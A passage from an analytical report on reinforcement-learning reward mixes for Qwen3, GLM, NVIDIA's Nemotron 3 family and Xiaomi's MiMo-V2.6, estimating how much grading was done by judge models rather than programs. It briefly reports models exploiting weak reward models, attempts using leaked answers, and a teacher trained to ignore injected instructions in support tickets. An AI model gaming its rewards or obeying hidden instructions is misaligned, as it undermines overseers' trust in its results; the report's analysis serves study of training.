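Step counts have the same problem, because Alibaba reports 170 steps for reasoning RL but gives no figure for general RL. If the general stage were also 170 steps long, half of all RL steps could contain judged tasks. If it were 1,700 steps long, like R1's second stage, the share could be 91% (calculated).

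The finished 235-billion-parameter model scored 85.7 on AIME 2024, against 85.1 at the end of reasoning RL, so the later fine-tuning and training with general rewards did not noticeably harm its competition mathematics. This one benchmark can't show that the general stage was small, because model-judged training on chat may change how a model writes while barely affecting its mathematics.

The other six Qwen3 models have no RL mix of their own because Alibaba trained them by distillation from the two larger models. They trained first on the larger models' answers and then by on-policy distillation, the method DeepSeek later used for V4. This took about a tenth of the GPU-hours of the four-stage process. The six models were therefore shaped by the rewards their teachers received, in proportions Alibaba hasn't published. Qwen3 32B, which Ai2 later used to judge Olmo 3's chat answers, was trained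 with the same unpublished mix.

Alibaba introduced Qwen3.5 in a February 2026 blog post subtitled "Towards native multimodal agents", according to the references of *Muted Distillation* (2026). Qwen3's count of 3,995 prompts shouldn't be assumed to apply to Qwen3.5, because a model built for agent work needs different tasks and a developer's RL can change a lot between two generations, as DeepSeek's reports show.

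### GLM-4.5 and the count of a single stage

The Chinese developer Z.ai also combined rules, reward models and feedback from other models in the general RL for GLM-4.5, which it released in July 2025 and described in a technical report that August. The report describes the general prompts by category and the instruction-following tasks by type of constraint. These descriptions cover the variety of the training but not the number of rewards each grader sets.

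The number of constraint types in a dataset is a poor guide to the number of prompts. Tülu 3's 14,973 checkable instructions used only 25 types of constraint, and another dataset could have many more types but far fewer prompts. A single prompt can also combine several constraints, some checked by code and some by a model. Whether that prompt counts as judged by a model then depends on how the developer combines the results.

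A prompt count for general RL alone would not be enough to work out the model-judged share of the whole run. In the models whose mixes are known, general stages contain most of the judged tasks, so the judged share is likely to be higher in a general stage than in the whole run, and lower in a reasoning stage. If a developer used 5,000 general prompts and 4,000 of them were judged by models, the general stage would be 80% model-judged. Adding 5,000 checked reasoning prompts would bring the share for the whole run to 40%, and adding 95,000 would bring it to 4% (calculated).

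It is also unsafe to fill the gap with another developer's figures. Combining Qwen3's reasoning prompts with DeepSeek's general prompts, as above, shows how sensitive the share is, but no one has trained a model on that combination. Developers choose the size of each stage to fit the others, and a small set of very hard reasoning problems may suit a recipe with long fine-tuning beforehand.

Z.ai has since released GLM-5 and GLM-5.2. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* ranks GLM-5.2 second to K3 among open-weight models on a general index of ability. The GLM-5 paper's subtitle, "from vibe coding to agentic engineering", suggests a shift towards tasks that tests can score, but it is weak evidence about which graders were used, and we can't work out reward shares for the newer GLM models from it.

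The figures from the three families measure quite different things:

| Model | Counted part | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | About 800,000 training examples for each mathematics reward model; 323 code problems kept from a sample of 1,000 | Number of RL prompts in each domain |
| Kimi K2 | Over 3,000 real and 20,000 synthetic tools for fine-tuning; capacity for over 10,000 simultaneous sandboxes | Number of RL tasks in the gym and under self-critique |
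| Kimi K3 | 51.2 million sandboxes for training and evaluation; nine teacher models | Which graders scored the attempts, and each teacher's weight |
| Qwen3 (32B and 235B) | 3,995 prompts in reasoning RL; 170 steps for the 235B model | Prompts, steps and weights in general RL |
| GLM-4.5 | Categories of general prompts and types of instruction constraint | How many rewards each type of grader set across all RL stages |

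## NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 reports

NVIDIA reported the number of RL tasks in each environment it listed for Nemotron 3 Nano, the smallest of a family of open-weight models. A judge model scored about 15,000 of the 350,000 tasks, or 4.3% (calculated). That figure excludes a separate RL stage in which a model scored every answer. For the larger models that followed in 2026, NVIDIA gave few counts and no ratios for the main RL stage.

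### The task list for Nemotron 3 Nano

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model with 31.6 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active for each token. After supervised fine-tuning, NVIDIA trained it with RL on all the listed environments at once, because training on one at a time often did lasting damage to other skills.

| Environment | Tasks | Share (calculated) | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
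| Competition mathematics | 17,000 and 104,000 | 34.6% | Not stated; presumably an answer check |
| Competitive programming | 22,000 | 6.3% | Up to 50 unit tests per problem |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 135,000 | 38.6% | Program checks the chosen option |
| Structured output | 9,000 | 2.6% | Program tests the output against a JSON schema |
| Checkable instructions | 46,000 | 13.2% | Program tests each constraint |
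| Multi-turn instructions | 3,000 | 0.9% | Judge model |
| Long-context questions | 12,000 | 3.4% | Judge model |
| Workplace tools | 690 | 0.2% | Program compares the final database with the correct one |
| Banking conversations | about 1,000 | 0.3% | Program compares the final database with the correct one |
| Total | about 349,700 | 100% | |

The two judged environments have 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, which together make up 4.3% of the 349,700 tasks. In the first, the judge decides whether the model has followed complex and sometimes subtle instructions throughout a conversation. In the second, each question draws on at least five documents totaling up to 32,000 tokens. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B wrote these questions, and another version judges the answers.

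The structured-output tasks keep the judged share low by rewarding only the format. The prompt asks for a summary of a document in a given JSON format, and a badly wrong summary can earn the full reward if it matches that format. NVIDIA left out a reward for the content to keep the environment simple.

### Why 4.3% may be too low

The calculation assumes that a program alone graded the mathematics. NVIDIA names the two datasets but not the grader, and its public catalogue includes several mathematics and science environments that combine a program with a judge.

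The task list may also be incomplete. It mentions only multiple choice, but NVIDIA says in its account of the science data that it converted multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and included both formats in this RL stage. The environment for the open-ended version uses a judge to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

| Reading | Judged tasks | All tasks | Model-judged share (calculated) |
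|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks as listed, with a program for mathematics | 15,000 | 349,700 | 4.3% |
| One open-ended question added for each multiple-choice one | 150,000 | 484,700 | 30.9% |
| Tasks as listed, with a judge for mathematics | 136,000 | 349,700 | 38.9% |
| Both changes | 271,000 | 484,700 | 55.9% |

The number of open-ended questions in the second and fourth rows is invented, so these figures only illustrate how much the omission could matter. In all the added cases, the judge would compare an answer with a known correct one.

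NVIDIA also removed every task that the fine-tuned model already solved on all attempts. The published counts seem to predate this filter, which may have removed a larger share of some kinds of task than others. If it had removed half of the program-scored tasks and none of the judged ones, the judged share would have risen from 4.3% to 8.2% (calculated).

### The missing batch ratio

Each training step used 128 prompts with 16 attempts at each. NVIDIA kept the ratio of domains the same in every batch but didn't publish it, so the batch-share formula needs assumed weights. A judge would score 15.2% of the tasks drawn if the seven domains into which NVIDIA groups the tasks had equal weight, and 22.2% if the nine environments in the table had equal weight (both calculated). If tasks were drawn in proportion to the number in each environment, a judge would score 4.3%, or five or six prompts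 per batch, compared with 28 at 22.2%.

NVIDIA kept the ratio between domains fixed, which makes the share of judged tasks easier to calculate than for MiniMax-M1, whose developer changed the weight of general tasks during training. Within each domain, NVIDIA drew tasks around a target pass rate and moved steadily from easy tasks to hard ones. When progress levelled off, the team measured the pass rates again with the best checkpoint and built a new schedule. One set of domain weights would be enough to calculate the judged share of batches for the whole stage, except that this share could shift slightly within instruction following, where checked and judged tasks may differ in difficulty.

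### How the GenRM compares 16 answers

Between two rounds of this multi-environment training, Nano went through RL from human feedback (RLHF), graded by a generative reward model (GenRM) that NVIDIA built from Qwen3-235B. NVIDIA trained the GenRM by RL too, graded by a program that deducted reward for each point by which the GenRM's scores differed from the reference scores in the preference data, and deducted 10 points for breaking the output format.

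The GenRM takes a conversation and two candidate answers, generates reasoning about the answers' strengths and weaknesses, and outputs three numbers. Two are helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, one for each answer. The third is a ranking from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

Comparing every pair of 16 answers to a prompt would take 120 calls to the GenRM. NVIDIA instead arranged the answers in a circle and used the GenRM to compare each answer with the next, ending with answer 16 and answer 1, which takes 16 calls. Each answer appears once in first place and once in second, which reduces the effect of any preference for one position. A batch of 128 prompts needs 2,048 calls, compared with 15,360 for all pairs (calculated).

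An answer's base reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores. If the two answers in a comparison get the same score, the ranking r breaks the tie:

first score = s + (3.5 − r)

second score = s + (r − 3.5)

If both answers score 4 and the ranking is 2, the first answer's score becomes 5.5 and the second's becomes 2.5. If the second answer scores 4 in its other comparison, with no tie, its base reward is 3.25.

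Using fewer comparisons makes the result noisier, because each answer gets two scores instead of 15. The result also depends on the answer's neighbours in the circle. An answer that ties at 4 with two slightly better neighbours can end up with 3.5, while an equally good answer between two slightly worse ones gets 4.5 (calculated). These differences should average out over many prompts, but within one group they can push training in the wrong direction.

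In early runs, the model wrote much longer reasoning even though the GenRM scored only the final answers. NVIDIA therefore added a length adjustment that favours shorter reasoning and shorter answers within each group, and a bonus for the shortest ones if their base reward is near the top of the group. With the published settings, these additions can separate two answers by up to 2 points (calculated), compared with the 4-point span of the helpfulness scale. The reward therefore combines model scores with length rules, but the whole stage counts as model-judged because the GenRM affects every attempt. The length adjustment shortened responses by 30% without lowering accuracy.

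### The unknown size of the human-feedback stage

NVIDIA ran RLHF on the prompts it had used to train the GenRM. They came from HelpSteer3 (a collection of human preferences), a commercially usable part of a public dataset of human votes on chatbot answers, and synthetic safety data. The report gives no total, so a reader would have to count the prompts in the released data. As hypothetical examples, 20,000 prompts would raise the model-judged share of all RL prompts from 4.3% to 9.5%, and 100,000 would raise it to 25.6%.

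The text doesn't give the number of steps in either stage. Both stages used 128 prompts and 16 attempts per step, so the step counts would show each stage's share of the tasks. If RLHF took a fifth of the steps, and judges scored 15.2% of the tasks in the remaining steps, models would have scored 32% of all tasks drawn (calculated).

Counting the compute used for grading would shift the balance further toward models. The GenRM uses 22 billion parameters for each token it generates, about seven times as many as Nano (calculated). NVIDIA doesn't report how long the GenRM's verdicts are.

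Unlike with Tülu 3, there are no preference pairs to add from a separate tuning stage. NVIDIA tried DPO to stop Nano from calling tools it didn't have, but RL worked about as well, and the released model wasn't trained with DPO.

### Judges under the label "verifiable rewards"

NVIDIA calls the stage with the nine environments reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), although a judge model scores two of them. In Tülu 3's RLVR stage, a program set every reward. A reader who assumed that NVIDIA uses the term the same way would wrongly put the share of NVIDIA's stage scored by a model at zero.

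The wider use of the label can be defended, since a judge that compares an answer with a reference does verify something. This argument fits the long-context questions, which NVIDIA generated together with their answers. It is weaker for the multi-turn instructions, where the judge has to interpret what the user wanted. The label now describes how NVIDIA organises its training, and readers have to look up the grader for each environment.

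### Nemotron 3 Super

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) uses the term RLVR much more broadly. The model has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and its RLVR stage covers 21 environments and 37 datasets, including chat, safety and instructions scored against a rubric. NVIDIA also used the GenRM throughout this stage and ran a separate RLHF stage at the end.

Adding the GenRM to the main mix brought Super closer to the plan for the whole family. In a white paper released with Nano, NVIDIA (2025) said that it trained the models on all tasks simultaneously, including chat, and found this more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training in separate stages. However, Nano's technical report lists no chat environment in the RLVR stage and describes using the GenRM only in RLHF. A reader could therefore use step counts to separate most of Nano's preference training from the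 rest, but this doesn't work for Super.

The Super report gives the batch size, 256 prompts with 16 attempts each, but no task counts by environment or domain ratios. At least three of the 21 environments probably depend on a model: chat and the two judged environments carried over from Nano. Three would be 14% of the environments (calculated), but their share of the tasks could be very different, since Nano's largest environment had almost 200 times as many tasks as its smallest.

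The only proportion NVIDIA reports is the share of RL prompts that asked Super to solve mathematics, science or programming tasks with little reasoning. These were 2% of all RL prompts at first, and NVIDIA later cut them to 1%. Their reward depended on both correctness and length, but we can't tell from the percentages whether checks or models scored the answers.

Tasks with tools are harder to classify than for Nano. For programming agents, search, terminal use and tool use in conversation, NVIDIA used a method called PivotRL. It takes a recorded attempt by an expert model, picks turns where the training model's choice of action is uncertain, and rewards that model for choosing an action similar to the expert's. A terminal task in this stage can therefore be rewarded by comparing single actions, without testing the finished work. The comparison method depends on the domain, and the report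 doesn't state which domains involve a model. One recorded attempt can also supply several training tasks, so the number of prompts wouldn't equal the number of complete jobs.

A later stage trained Super on whole software-engineering tasks. The repository's tests set the reward at 0 or 1, without a judge. NVIDIA kept this stage separate because the attempts took much longer, not because of how they were graded.

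### Nemotron 3 Ultra

The largest model, with 550 billion parameters, had a single RLVR stage with an even wider scope. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists environments including mathematics, code, safety, chat, office work, search and general usability. The report gives neither task counts nor ratios for this stage. Each batch had 8,192 attempts, with 16 per prompt, or 512 prompts (calculated).

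NVIDIA does not publish the ratio, but it reports that as the number of environments grew, each domain supplied fewer tasks to each batch, which weakened the training signal for that domain. To address this, the company trained more than ten specialist teacher models and transferred their skills to Ultra through on-policy distillation, as DeepSeek did with V4.

The teachers had different kinds of graders, and these were not always the kind their subjects would suggest. The safety teacher for agents learned to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents such as support tickets. A program scored it by checking whether it had called the tool named in the hidden instruction. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 had a reward model for harmlessness. The instruction-following teacher learned from programs, judges and RLHF together. The search teacher learned from recorded searches and had no RL of its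 own.

For the chat teacher, NVIDIA built a new GenRM from Ultra. It had noticed that larger models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially if the reward model was smaller or less capable. Judging therefore takes more compute as models grow, even if the share of tasks scored by a reward model stays the same.

The only clear RL task count is for the competitive-programming teacher, which trained on about 3,500 problems with test cases. NVIDIA doesn't report how much weight each teacher had in the distillation, so the overall split between checks and models can't be calculated from the rewards in the main stage or from those used to train the teachers.

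### Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes one stage that applies RLVR and RLHF jointly, whereas NVIDIA presented them as separate stages for the previous generation. The software sends each attempt to the verifier or reward model for its environment. The report again omits the ratio of RLVR to RLHF.

The label "RLVR" became even less reliable here. According to the distillation section, the student and its teachers all started from the checkpoint after 120 steps of this joint stage. Elsewhere the report calls this the "text-RLVR checkpoint", although a reward model had scored part of the training. NVIDIA (2026) released Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model, on August 11. The report summarises its simpler recipe as supervised fine-tuning and RLVR. Because NVIDIA also uses "RLVR" for training partly scored by a reward model, Lightning's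 training may still have used a GenRM.

At 512 prompts per step, the first 120 steps of Super's joint stage would have drawn about 61,000 prompts (calculated). The report lists 2,847 competitive-programming problems in one new environment but doesn't give the size of the whole prompt pool. It also states that about 4% of RL prompts specified medium reasoning effort.

NVIDIA published the batch mix for one of the teachers, the reasoning teacher, which trained on batches of 256 prompts: 90% science, 5% mathematics and 5% programming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the science and mathematics answers, and tests scored the code. The judge therefore scored 95% of the prompts (calculated), unless a program settled some answers first. Nano's 4.3% came from the same broad kind of training. The difference comes mostly from the choice of grader for questions with known answers, and much less from any shift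 towards open-ended requests.

For the chat teacher, NVIDIA replaced the circular comparisons with comparisons of every answer against one fixed response from Google's Gemma 4 31B, much as MiniMax-M1's judge used a prepared response. Sixteen answers would still need 16 calls, but each answer now appears in one comparison instead of two (calculated), and its score no longer depends on neighbouring answers. The reward is the mean of scores on separate rubrics.

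Super's distillation had two stages, the first with 30 steps of 512 prompts each and the second with 40 steps of 1,024 each. The report gives each teacher's share of the prompts in both stages.

| Teacher | Main reward in the teacher's own RL | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Both stages (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (chat) | GenRM | 20% | 30% | 27.3% |
| Vision tool use | Correct outcome; grader not stated | 15% | 20% | 18.6% |
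| Vision reasoning | Programs | 0% | 20% | 14.5% |
| Video | Programs | 0% | 20% | 14.5% |
| Agentic tasks | Not stated | 35% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Reasoning | Judge model for 95% of tasks | 25% | 0% | 6.8% |
| Frozen copy of the student | Earlier training | 5% | 10% | 8.6% |

About 34% of the distillation prompts went to teachers whose own RL relied mainly on a model's judgment, and 29% to teachers whose RL was scored by programs (calculated). These are the most detailed mixing figures in the Nemotron reports, but they aren't reward shares, because no verifier scores the student's attempts during distillation. The joint RL stage, whose mix is unknown, also affected all the teachers.

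NVIDIA later compressed this model for use on personal computers. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports further RLHF with the Ultra GenRM, followed by RL on tool use and software engineering. It gives batch sizes of 512 and 1,024 attempts for the last two, but no number of steps or tasks, so how much of this training was RLHF is unknown.

### What outsiders can recover

NVIDIA releases much of the material needed to fill these gaps. Its environment software, NeMo Gym, separates the program that runs an attempt, the model that writes the text and the "resource server" that calculates the reward. Readers can check a resource server's code to see whether it calls a judge, which could settle how Nano's mathematics was graded. Anyone may run and change the software under its Apache 2.0 licence.

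Readers can count the prompts in the released RL datasets. For Nano, they could count the preference prompts and look for the open-ended science questions missing from the task list. NVIDIA says that most of Super's 21 environments are public, so a recount might miss some. For Ultra, the company has released post-training data and the GenRM, so others could measure how much computation a GenRM verdict takes.

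The batch ratios are harder to recover from lists of tasks. NVIDIA took some prompts for a later training step from a public dataset called Nemotron-RL-Super-Training-Blends. Its name suggests that it preserves the mixtures used in RL. If it does, the proportions of its rows might give the missing weights for Super. A reader would first have to check that each row records its environment and that the training software read the file without resampling it.

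Even then, others couldn't exactly repeat the filter NVIDIA used to remove Nano tasks that were too easy, because the fine-tuned checkpoint behind it isn't among the models NVIDIA lists as released. NVIDIA also releases only data it has the right to redistribute. NeMo Gym keeps changing, so the grader in today's code may differ from the one used to score Nano in 2025.

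## Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 report

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 report gives each domain's percentage of the RL run but no total number of tasks, whereas NVIDIA published task counts but no batch ratio for Nemotron 3 Nano. In about 72% of the MiMo-V2.6 run, tests or rules decide whether an attempt passes, but in most of those tasks a model can also change the reward.

Xiaomi released the two open-weight models in September 2026, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026). Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters, with 42 billion active for each token, and Flash has 310 billion, with 15 billion active. Xiaomi describes their training in a technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

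| Domain | Share (printed) | Prompts per batch (calculated) | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic and competitive coding | 68% | 1,066 | Tests; a model also adjusts the reward for agentic tasks |
| General tool use | 12% | 188 | Yes-or-no criteria, some checked by code and some by a model |
| Aesthetic design | 13% | 204 | Judge model, with similarity measures where there is a target to copy |
| Context following | 3% | 47 | Not described |
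| Cybersecurity | 4% | 63 | Rules |
| Total | 100% | 1,568 | |

Each training step uses 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or 25,088 attempts. The third column assumes that the percentages are batch shares.

### Shares of tasks or of batches

The report introduces the percentages with the words "Our RL tasks span various domains", which could refer to the pool of tasks or to the tasks drawn for training. The description of the training software suggests the second. A component called the Sample Mixer has a target number of prompts per training step for each data source. A filter discards prompts where all attempts pass or all fail, and only the remaining prompts count towards the target. Xiaomi therefore had to choose proportions for its batches, and the printed percentages are probably those proportions, though the report doesn't state this.

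Xiaomi also showed the training live on a public dashboard. TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026) lists the dashboard's reward curves, rollout counts, step timing and computing costs, but no breakdown by domain. 爱范儿's Chinese article *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026) gives two dashboard readings: about 301,000 samples for Pro at step 12 and about 426,000 for Flash at step 17. Multiplying the steps by 25,088 gives 301,056 and 426,496, so a "sample" in the log is one attempt, and every step had a full batch. The readings confirm the batch size but don't show what the percentages measure.

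Even if the figures are batch shares, they aren't shares of tokens, because the average number of tokens the model generated per attempt varied 90-fold across 25 data sources that Xiaomi profiled.

### Graders outside coding

Cybersecurity is the only domain that the report describes as scored purely by rules. The model gets the source code and a compiled version of a real program and must construct an input that triggers a particular known bug. A tool that detects memory errors reports the type of error and the function where the program crashed. The attempt succeeds only if both match the original bug report. Xiaomi decided against a judge model here because judges gave different verdicts on the same input across runs.

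For general tool use, the model works in a simulated office environment with files, databases and software. Each task has a rubric of small yes-or-no items. Code checks facts such as a value in a database or the format of a file, and a version of MiMo-V2.6 from before RL judges more open-ended content. The report doesn't give the proportion of items that the model judges or explain how the items combine into a reward. Some tasks may have only code-checked items, which would make their rewards verifiable.

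The report describes two kinds of visual task. In open-ended design, such as building a website to a user's request, a model scores each result against a rubric that covers whether it runs, follows the instructions and has a sound layout. Once the rubrics were stable, Xiaomi added a comparison of all the results for the same prompt, which rewards the clearly stronger ones. In the second kind, the model being trained reproduces a given image or page. Programs do most of this scoring by measuring similarity, for example pixel by pixel, and a model adds an overall assessment. It is unclear whether the 13% for "aesthetic design" covers both kinds, but a model helps score both.

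The report doesn't describe the grader for context following. Moonshot used a judge model to check Kimi K2's faithfulness to supplied text, and NVIDIA used one for Nano's long-context questions, but a program could score such tasks if they have short answers. Xiaomi describes its coding graders only for "code agent tasks", in which the model works on a software project over many turns. That leaves out competitive coding, which other developers score with tests alone. This is a larger gap because the report doesn't say how much of the 68% is competitive coding.

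### Multiplying the test result by two rubric scores

Agentic coding tasks start with tests, some of them written by models. For tasks based on requests from Xiaomi employees' daily work, for instance, agents wrote the tests. To check the tests, Xiaomi had a coding agent attempt each task four times and a second agent judge the solutions independently. If the second agent disagreed with the test results, the task needed further review.

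The tests can't distinguish a clean solution from a clumsy one that also passes, so Xiaomi added a model's assessment in two ways, each for a separate group of tasks. It used Groupwise Reward Synthesis for some of the tasks that the model usually solves. Before training, an agent studies several attempts at the task and writes two rubrics, one for the quality of the solution and one for the way the model worked, such as whether it checked the effects of its changes. During training, a grader agent enters the environment of each attempt and scores it on both. The reward is a hybrid:

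R_i = R_test · S_solution · S_behaviour

The test result is 1 or 0, so an attempt that fails gets no reward however well it scores on the rubrics. The following example uses invented scores for four attempts at one task. The report doesn't specify the scale, so the example assumes 0 to 1. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, without the length penalty that Xiaomi also used.

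| Attempt | Test result | Solution score | Behaviour score | Reward | Advantage | Advantage from tests alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | +0.46 | +0.25 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.15 | +0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.75 |

Attempt C passes every test, but its reward is below the group's mean of about 0.35, so training makes it less likely. If the reward came from tests alone, training would have reinforced it as strongly as attempt A. The grader has the most influence when all the attempts pass, which happens often with easy tasks. The tests then give every attempt the same reward, and any differences come from the rubric scores.

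### Ranking the solutions that pass

For the remaining agentic coding tasks, Xiaomi mainly used Groupwise Advantage Redistribution. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it in more detail. The grader examines all the attempts at a task together, including the failed ones, and can read the code and run its own checks. It then ranks the passing solutions on five criteria: the general approach, the precision of the changes, whether they go beyond what the task needs, their side effects, and consistency with the existing code.

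The ranking gives each passing solution a quality factor f_i. In the settings for Flash, the best solution in the top tier gets 1 and others in that tier get 0.9. The middle tier gets between 0.85 and 0.4, and the lowest tier gets 0.2. Multiplying the advantages by these factors would reduce the total credit for passing solutions, so the software scales them back up by a common factor λ:

λ = Σ_j A_j / Σ_j f_j A_j

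A′_i = λ · f_i · A_i

Both sums run over the passing attempts. The advantages of failed attempts stay the same. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass. The mean reward of all 16 is 0.25, so each passing attempt starts with an advantage of 0.75 and each failed one with −0.25.

| Attempt | Quality factor | Original advantage | After the quality factor | After rescaling (λ ≈ 1.36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the top tier | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
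| Second in the top tier | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Only one in the middle tier | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| In the lowest tier | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Each of the 12 failed attempts | none | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The passing attempts' advantages add up to 3 before and after the redistribution, but the best attempt now has five times the influence of the worst. The worst passing attempt still has a positive advantage, unlike attempt C in the first example.

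Xiaomi capped λ, at 1.5 for Flash. If all four passing solutions were in the lowest tier, λ would have to be 5 to restore the total. With the cap, each passing solution would have an advantage of about 0.36 and each failed one about −0.12 (calculated), after the software recentres the group so that its advantages add up to zero. The grader can therefore also weaken the signal from a whole group.

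The ranking leaves the advantages as the tests set them if all the passing solutions tie in the top tier or the grader's output is unusable. It also changes nothing if only one attempt passes, unless that attempt's quality factor is so low that the cap on λ applies. If the grader confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked or external answer, it overrules the test and the reward becomes 0. In Xiaomi's logs, such attempts stayed below 2% throughout training. The report doesn't give the share of groups in which the ranking changed the advantages.

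### Different shares from the same run

The run can count as mostly checked or mostly model-judged, depending on how those terms are defined. These figures are based on the assumptions that the printed percentages are batch shares and that tests score competitive coding.

| Description | Domains counted | Share of tasks drawn (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or rules decide pass or fail | Coding and cybersecurity | 72% |
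| A model can affect the reward, without a test that decides pass or fail | General tool use and design | up to 25% |
| A model can affect the reward in any way | Agentic coding, general tool use and design | up to 93%, minus competitive coding |
| The report describes only rules | Cybersecurity | 4% |

Context following could add 3 percentage points to any of these rows. For example, if competitive coding made up 10% of the run, a model could affect the reward for up to 83% of tasks, or 86% if a judge also scored context following. The last row would rise from 4% to 14% if tests alone scored competitive coding.

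The definition used for the other developers counts a hybrid reward as model-judged, so their shares should be compared with the third row. Xiaomi kept the tests and added a model to judge the solutions that passed, so the comparison is misleading without the first row. NVIDIA's 4.3% for Nano and a figure above 80% for MiMo-V2.6 would otherwise suggest that Xiaomi had largely given up tests. Chat accounts for all of Olmo 3's judged prompts, but it does not explain Xiaomi's high figure, because Xiaomi lists no chat domain.

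Tests or rules score 57% (calculated) of the tasks that Xiaomi released, which differs from the other counts. The release has about 3,000 tasks in coding, 1,000 in cybersecurity, 1,000 in office work and 2,000 in web development. For coding, the list gives only "executable tests" as the grader and leaves out the rubric scores and the ranking. The tasks are meant for other researchers to use, and the mix in Xiaomi's own run can't be worked out from them.

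These shares cover only part of post-training. After the mixed RL run, Xiaomi used on-policy distillation to combine the skills of several teacher models. For open-ended tasks where reliable rewards were hard to design, it trained the teachers with supervised fine-tuning instead of RL.

### The cost of grading

Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. Its report also gives the share of Pro's spending that went to grading. The Olmo 3 and MiniMax-M1 reports don't give this share for their models.

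| Part of Pro's RL | Share of cost (printed) | Cost (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Generating attempts (rollout) | 43.8% | $1.14 million |
| Updating the model (training) | 43.5% | $1.13 million |
| Grading | 12.7% | $0.33 million |

For every dollar Xiaomi spent on generating attempts, it spent 29 cents on grading them (calculated). The dashboard shows that Pro's run had cost $806,349 by step 12, or about $2.68 per attempt. If grading made up the same share of the cost at that point, it cost about 34 cents per attempt (calculated). Answer matching alone would cost almost nothing, so the amount spent on grading is strong evidence that models did a lot of it.

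The 12.7% can't be converted into a share of tasks, because it combines graders with very different workloads. The coding grader may read long records of 16 attempts and run code, while a rubric judge may answer a few yes-or-no questions about one file. It is also unclear whether the 12.7% includes running tests. The training software runs them in the same loop as the attempt, so Xiaomi may have counted them under rollout.

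Dong and colleagues first graded coding attempts with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which took about 2,000 seconds per group of attempts. They replaced it with a pre-RL version of Pro, which took about 600 seconds per group and graded the attempts of both Pro and Flash. If all 1,066 coding prompts in a batch went through this grader, each step would require about 178 hours of grading time (calculated). Xiaomi graded many groups at once while the model worked on other tasks, so grading did not hold up the run.

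### Training with and without the online grader

To measure the effect of the ranking method, Xiaomi trained Flash on coding tasks alone, with 128 prompts per step and 16 attempts per prompt. One run used only test results, and another added the grader and the redistribution of credit. A third used the quality factors to lower the advantages of weaker solutions without scaling the total back up. The table shows results at step 28 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-development tasks.

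| Measure | Tests only | Quality factors without rescaling | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 50.2% | 56.2% | 62.2% |
| Average turns per attempt | 132.3 | 143.5 | 111.6 |
| Average tokens per attempt | 191,900 | 236,000 | 172,900 |

The tests-only run reached 58.5% at step 20, then fell to 50.2%, and Xiaomi stopped it at step 28. Its attempts had grown longer, and more of them hit the length limit. The full-method run kept improving and peaked at 63.4% at step 44. On SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, the tests-only run levelled off at about 59%, while the full-method run reached 62.5% at step 52.

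The third run suggests that a good grader isn't enough. It also used quality factors, but its DeepSWE score fell from 56.5% at step 18 to 48.8% at step 20 before partly recovering. It lowered the credit for passing solutions without changing the penalties for failed ones, which left the penalties too strong. By step 30, its average training attempt had grown from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens, compared with growth from 46,500 to 69,900 under the full method. How a judge's assessment is converted into an advantage can therefore matter as much as whether there is a judge. A reward share doesn't measure either effect.

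The gain of 12 percentage points at step 28 probably overstates what the grader contributed to the released models. The tests-only run was already collapsing by then, and the full method's best checkpoint was only about five points above the tests-only score at step 20. The coding runs also averaged the training loss over tokens, while the main run averaged it over prompts, which Xiaomi says stops responses from growing too quickly, so the main run had another safeguard against the problem that ruined the tests-only run. Xiaomi reports no mixed-domain run without the grader, and the coding comparison doesn't test the method that multiplies test results by rubric scores.

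Xiaomi also had Claude Opus 5 compare the quality of solutions to 30 DeepSWE tasks, with the run that produced each solution hidden. At the last shared checkpoint, the full method averaged 4.03 out of 5, against 3.70 for tests only. Opus 5 was not the grader used in training, but it applied the same five criteria, so the result shows that the model learned what the grader rewarded. Finding out whether human maintainers would also prefer the code would require reviews by the maintainers themselves.

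## What closed laboratories disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their strongest models but keep the trained parameters private. With each new model they publish a system card, which mainly covers capabilities, tests and safeguards. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't state how many RL tasks were used, what type of grader scored them, or what share was scored by checks or by models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, gives far more detail. Its counts add up to over 5.5 million RL tasks, but they only narrow the share judged by models to between about 2% and 97% (calculated).

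### OpenAI's system cards

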